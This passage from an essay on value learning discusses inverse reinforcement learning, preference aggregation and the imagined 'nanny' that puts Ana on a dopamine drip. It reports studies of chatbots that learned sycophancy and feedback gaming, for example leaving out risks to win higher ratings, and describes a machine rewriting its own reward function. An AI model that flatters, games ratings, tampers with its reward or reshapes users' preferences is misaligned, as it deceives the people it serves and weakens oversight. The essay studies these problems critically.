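Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where a model supports a claim it should have corrected or qualified. In three collections of human judgments, the answer people preferred was slightly more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. This gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

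The effect was larger when models had information about the user. Across 14 models and 3,298 test messages, placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A previous conversation also raised it, even one with somebody else. This is a problem for value learning, which depends on machines knowing a lot about the people they serve. The exact figures may depend on how the models were tested. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which measured flattery changed substantially when users phrased the same thing as a question instead of an assertion.

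### How close this comes to the nanny

The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment failed in much the same way as the nanny. In training, they learned to give replies that won users' approval by being bad for them, and the ratings did not reveal the harm. OpenAI's trial users also approved of the version that the company had to withdraw.

Neither case involved force. Users could close the window, and OpenAI could replace the model within days, whereas nobody can stop the nanny.

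It is also less clear that the chatbots changed what anyone wanted. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because it exploits weaknesses people already have, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a person's values. Their closest case to the drip is the chatbot that gave advice about risky decisions and learned to leave out the drawbacks. Users who then took the risk enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The researchers had arranged for the risk to turn out well, which they admit is unrealistic.

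Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which flattering models made people more dependent on AI, more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. A person who depends on a chatbot may use it more and rate it more highly, which would reward the chatbot for creating the dependence. But these experiments don't show that any developer's training has produced this feedback loop.

### Remedies and their costs

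One remedy is to shorten the machine's horizon, the length of time over which it adds up reward. A machine that looks one evening ahead won't connect Ana's drip, because −20 is less than 2. A machine that looks two evenings ahead will, because −20 + 30 = 10 is more than 4. The shorter horizon also protects Ana only if the first dose is unpleasant. If she rated it at +5, even the one-evening machine would connect the drip. And if somebody else had already put her on it, that machine would leave her on it as long as she rated the next evening at +30.

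A short horizon can make some kinds of influence worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the site its users' trust later. Only a system that looks further ahead will count that loss, which they say is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A short horizon also rules out useful projects that take time, such as teaching someone a difficult subject. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people grow tired of. It wouldn't help with the drip if satisfaction is measured by the ratings Ana gives at the time, because those ratings are far higher on the drip than they would be if she were left alone.

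Designers could instead penalise the machine for changing people. To stop the drip, the penalty would have to exceed 230, the difference between 250 and 20. The same penalty would stop the machine from suggesting the choir. The machine would also need to know how Ana's preferences would have developed without it, which nobody can observe once it is part of her life. The strictest version forbids the machine from altering that development at all, which leaves it with no permitted action in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples.

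Asking the earlier Ana gives the right answer about the drip, which she rates at −200 over the ten evenings. Relying on earlier preferences works less well when people have good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation or may have recovered. A therapy chatbot that followed a patient's initial preferences could keep encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought the patient came with.

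The earlier self can even ask for a change that the later self regrets. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes. The outcome also depends on when the machine first measures a person's preferences. If Ana is already on the drip by then, the machine records staying on it as her "initial" preference.

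Carroll and colleagues proposed the unanimous rule in the table themselves. It allows the machine to change a person when every version of that person would be at least as well off by its own standards. The original Ana would veto both the drip and the choir. When the rule permits only inaction, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a different way to stop a machine from rigging what it learns. A machine told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put it in. They would instead tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the machine on. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but that wouldn't change which reward function it had to maximise. In the grid world, an agent with a rule like this collected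 the stethoscope when both parents would have said "doctor", without needing to ask them.

The designers would have to define in advance what counts as Ana's answer, and the machine would have to work out what she would have said if it had never been turned on. If they got the definition wrong, she couldn't fix it by telling the machine. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the machine can influence the people who modify it. They hope someone will find a compromise that is almost unriggable and easier to correct, but they don't offer one.

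## Whose values, and whether a reward function can hold them

Suppose a machine could infer Ana's reward function exactly, without misreading her mistakes or changing what she wants. It would know how she rates every option, including the drip. Critics of IRL argue that it still might not know her values. A machine that serves many people would also have to deal with their disagreements.

### What people do and what they ought to do

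The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Spizzirri (2026) applies this to value learning in *The Specification Trap*. Someone who picks option A over option B may be acting on a deep moral commitment, a whim, pressure to conform or a misunderstanding. Even if we knew which, we would only have a fact about the person. A machine that watched a bigoted community could learn bigotry by correctly inferring the community's values.

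Russell argues that a machine should predict people's preferences without adopting them. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that "putting in values" is exactly the mistake to avoid. He wants machines to learn a separate model of each person's preferences. That would take billions of models, but he points out that Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* adds that a robot, unlike an employee, "has no interests of its own". So learning that a person is cruel gives the machine no reason to become cruel itself.

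This addresses the worry that the machine would copy a cruel neighbour, but the machine could still help him be cruel, because its only objective is to satisfy human preferences and his include cruelty. Russell lists how to handle the preferences of evil people as an open problem.

Spizzirri would add that the objective of satisfying preferences is itself a moral premise that no behavioural data can support. That is right, so designers must supply the premise themselves, and Hume's argument doesn't show that they can't. One such premise, "Help people get what they want unless it harms others", is much shorter than a list of everything people want, though somebody still has to define harm.

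Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, might hope that a machine could discover them from enough evidence about people. Spizzirri replies that realists disagree about what the facts are. It is also unclear how anyone would check whether a machine had found them or only learned the biases of the people it watched.

### Values that may not fit on one scale

A reward function gives every option a number, so of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If he is right, there are no correct weights for combining these values into a single number.

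*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without thinking they are equal. If they were equal, an extra $100 a year in the new country would decide the choice, but it probably wouldn't. Suppose people in this position choose each country half the time, with or without the $100. A machine that assumes noisily rational choice would infer that the countries are equally good and the money is worth nothing. The paper cites experiments that found incomplete preferences of this kind in real people.

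One technical reply is to keep a separate score for each value and reject an option only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. For Ana, this rules out television, because a call gives her more pleasure and more company. It doesn't rule out the drip, which gives more pleasure than a call but less company. Spizzirri objects that the machine still has to choose among the remaining options, so it must weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person.

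Asking seems a good answer in Ana's case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should recognise hard choices, help people understand them, and not pretend to know which option is best. This suits rare, important decisions like emigration or a permanent drip, but is less practical for a system that weighs free expression against safety in millions of posts a day. Assistance games don't remove the difficulty either because, as Spizzirri points out, they still treat it as certain that Ana has a utility function, even when the machine is uncertain which one.

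Spizzirri also argues that powerful machines will change what values mean in practice. Suppose designers tell a machine to get people's consent, and define consent as explicit approval. If people become attached to the machine, they may approve things they would otherwise refuse, and that approval would still count as consent. Regular retraining helps, but the machine pursues a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri would prefer a machine whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, and leaves open whether anyone can build one.

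These arguments give good reasons to expect any fixed reward function to be incomplete, but they don't show how much harm that incompleteness would cause. A reward function could be useless for decisions about emigration and still correctly rate forcing someone onto a dopamine drip as terrible.

### The reasons behind a choice

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, objects that a utility function records how much someone values an outcome but not why. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. He calculates the value of an outcome *o* as

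V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much she values outcome o for its own sake, and Impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of each other outcome xᵢ. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. With r at zero, being vaccinated is still worth 6 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

A machine using IRL might conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and keep offering her injections after flu had died out. It was similarly unclear whether Ana enjoys her calls or makes them to keep her friends. An MDP can represent either account, because it separates the reward for an outcome from the outcome's effects. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the tools for this, so his objection applies mainly to methods that treat a person's preferences as if they were basic rewards.

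Knowing people's reasons would help a machine predict what they think of options they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can infer that he wouldn't want one there. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want one either. In the same way, a machine could infer that if Ana calls her friends because she cares about them, she probably doesn't want a dopamine drip that would end the friendships.

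But the machine would need to identify where Ana's reasons stop. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. If the machine inferred that Ana's friends were likewise only a means to pleasure, the drip would be a more efficient means, and studying her reasons would have led the machine to the nanny's goal. De Font-Reaulx himself considers it empirically implausible that everything people value is based on pleasure and pain.

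### Combining different people's rewards

The usual theoretical case for adding up people's preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, he assumed that everyone has the same beliefs and follows the standard axioms of expected utility. If the machine follows the axioms too, and always prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

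U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because a decision-maker who didn't know which person they would be should assign the same probability to being each one.

Equal weights are only meaningful if everyone's rewards are in the same units, and behaviour doesn't reveal the units, so someone has to decide how to compare them. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat. Ana chooses a quiet evening over a party 80% of the time, and Ben chooses the party 90% of the time. If β is 1 for both, the quiet evening is worth 1.39 more to Ana and the party is worth 2.20 more to Ben, so the party wins. If Ben's β is 2, the same choices mean the party is worth only 1.10 more to him, so the quiet evening wins.

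Even with comparable units, different rules for combining people's rewards give different results. Suppose six people must all have the same arrangement every evening. One cares only about pleasure, while the other five want company and slightly dislike pleasure. The weights are those in the earlier table of Ana's possible reward functions.

| Rule | Call a friend | Television | Drip | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
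| Add up the rewards | 8.5 | 0.2 | 19.3 | Drip |
| Borda count | 11 | 5 | 2 | Call |
| Use the lowest reward anyone gets | 1.3 | −0.1 | −10 | Call |

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF is equivalent to this rule when it combines many people's comparisons. The rule ignores how strongly people feel, which protects the five here but could hurt a minority elsewhere. If most judges don't notice that a joke demeans a particular group, a system trained on their choices will learn to tell it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to give more weight to the people the harm affects most, or in some cases to allow a veto.

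Russell told Gardels that a machine that adds up utilities would still respect differences between people, because a decision that affects only some of them would reflect their preferences. The machine could put the one enthusiast on the drip and let the other five phone their friends. When a decision affects everyone, he said, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether a machine, the UN or God. This is a good reply to the charge that machines would impose one set of values. But Russell also said that a person's right to life outweighs "every time" someone else's religious belief that requires killing them. In a sum of utilities, enough believers with strong enough preferences could outweigh one life, so this limit is a moral rule that he adds separately.

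People's concern for each other also makes it harder to add up their preferences. If Ana agrees to parties only to please Ben, a machine that takes her agreement as a preference of her own will count his enjoyment twice. Villin and Dimitrakakis, in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use IRL to try to separate people's own preferences from their concern for others.

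Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up the idea of one machine that maximises humanity's combined preferences, because they think the calculation would be too hard and whoever built the machine would probably impose their own values. They propose many systems instead, each following standards that the affected people have negotiated for its role. A rule that household assistants may not drug anyone without consent would stop the nanny without anyone having to calculate what the drip was worth. People would still have to agree on who gets a say in the rules.

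### Learning altruism from a video game

Another approach is to learn a reward function for each culture. The computer scientist Rajesh Rao, quoted by the University of Washington (2025), argues against hard-coding universal values into AI and says machines could learn values as children do, by observing the people around them. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study on which Rao was the senior researcher, tested this idea with 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino.

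The participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which players cook and deliver onion soup. Another player, secretly a bot, had to walk further for its onions and kept asking for help. Participants could give it onions, but this took time away from making their own soup. In the first 60-second round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants.

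The researchers then used maximum entropy IRL to learn a reward function for each group. An onion in the other player's hands was worth 0.27 times as much as one in the agent's own pot in the Latino group's reward function, and 0.08 times as much in the White group's. In six new kitchen layouts, the Latino group's learned rewards again favoured sharing more than the White group's did. In a separate simulation, agents decided at each step whether to donate money to a poorer agent, and the agent trained on the Latino group donated more often.

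The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers linked the two tasks by hand. They told the agent to treat "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and reused the same reward. They also didn't test whether people in the two groups would donate differently.

It is also doubtful that the numbers represent cultural values. Individuals varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, so many White participants shared more than many Latino ones. The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. The difference in sharing was statistically significant only in the first round. Participants whom the bot had helped in the second round shared significantly more in the third, so brief help from a bot affected the behaviour the researchers used to measure a group's values.

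These agents adopted the altruism they inferred as their own goal, whereas Russell wants machines only to predict it. Adopting it makes the risk of copying vice more direct. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could learn prejudice from a group where it is common, and suggest filtering what the agent observes and does. The filters would need a standard that didn't come from the group's behaviour.

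### Learning what each value means

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement*, try to learn values that have ordinary names, such as sustainability. Their method first learns what each value means from comparisons, such as which of two routes is more sustainable and by how much. It then uses IRL to infer how much weight a particular person gives each value.

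They tested this in two simulations. In the first, firefighters balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives even at great risk). The method recovered the weights almost exactly and correctly predicted more than 99% of preferences between pairs of action sequences. The second simulated drivers balancing sustainability, comfort and efficiency on part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. The table shows the weights for the three values in that order.

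| Driver's real weights | Inferred weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about sustainability, but the method gave it a weight of 0.15. In the simulation, driving on faster roads also tended to use less fuel, so different weights led to the same routes. As with Ana's calls, more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. If a new road was fast but took a lot of fuel to drive, the machine might wrongly keep this driver off it.

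Named values make such errors easier to notice, since someone could ask the driver whether sustainability matters. But the method assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value, and it combines values as a weighted sum. It therefore sets aside Berlin's objection. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the assumption of shared meanings may fail in multicultural societies, and they haven't yet tested the method on real people.

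### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a different target, coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act on those wishes where they largely agree. De Font-Reaulx's example of a man who smokes only because he thinks smoking is harmless shows the appeal. A machine serving his present preference would buy him cigarettes, but one serving his extrapolated preference would not.

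Bostrom discusses the proposal in *Superintelligence*. One attraction is that it leaves room for moral progress instead of permanently fixing today's views. It also gives people less reason to fight over who programs the machine, since groups with opposed ideals can each expect people to favour theirs once better informed. But the designers would have to decide whose wishes to include, and the improved wishes might still conflict.

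There are no data on what these better-informed people would choose, so the machine would have to simulate them or predict their choices. Learning more is also different from becoming a better person, and someone has to define what "better" means. People could state preferences about how to settle such questions, but Spizzirri objects that those preferences would conflict too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is far from clear how to put the idea into practice.

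Extrapolation doesn't rule out the drip in principle. If hedonism is true, better-informed people might come to want it. The machine would then connect them because they had good reasons to agree, which is very different from what the nanny does. But if its prediction were wrong, it could force the drip on people who refused it and describe this as what they really wanted.

### Learning a goal as ethical reasoning

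In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that a machine that has to learn its final goal may become ethical in the process. He begins with Bostrom's view that programmers can't fully specify a complex goal. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, or if nobody is left alive to use it. The machine must therefore learn what its goal means.

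Petersen argues that a machine can learn a final goal by using coherence as its standard, meaning how well all its beliefs and possible goals fit together. One objection is that any standard the machine used to judge whether it had the right final goal would be its real final goal. Petersen replies that coherence is substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they want from life.

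Coherence alone doesn't make anyone ethical. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. So he adds an argument about identity, starting with a woman called Hortense who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

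Because people can copy and modify software, there may be no sharp line between a program's future self and its successor. Petersen argues that a machine that expects its successors to carry on its goals should see itself as carrying on its designers' goals. It would then realise that they wanted paperclips to hold paper together. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the machine would eventually look for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks this is plausibly ethical reasoning, and notes that it looks much like Yudkowsky's proposal.

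The weakest step in Petersen's argument seems to be the one from successors to designers. A machine can want its successors to share its goals without accepting that it should share its designers' goals, just as people who use contraception don't adopt natural selection's "goal". Petersen could reply that a machine with an unfinished goal has more need to consult its makers, but the machine might complete the goal coherently in some other way. Petersen himself puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

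He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as maximising the number of paperclips of one exact size, shape and alloy. A machine told to "make us happy" would have to work out what that means, so his argument might apply to it. The argument wouldn't apply to a machine told to maximise a precise measure of activity in the brain's pleasure circuits. It also wouldn't apply to a machine that adopted the weights fitted to Ana's evenings as its final goal, with pleasure and company already defined, because that machine would have nothing left to learn about what its goal meant.
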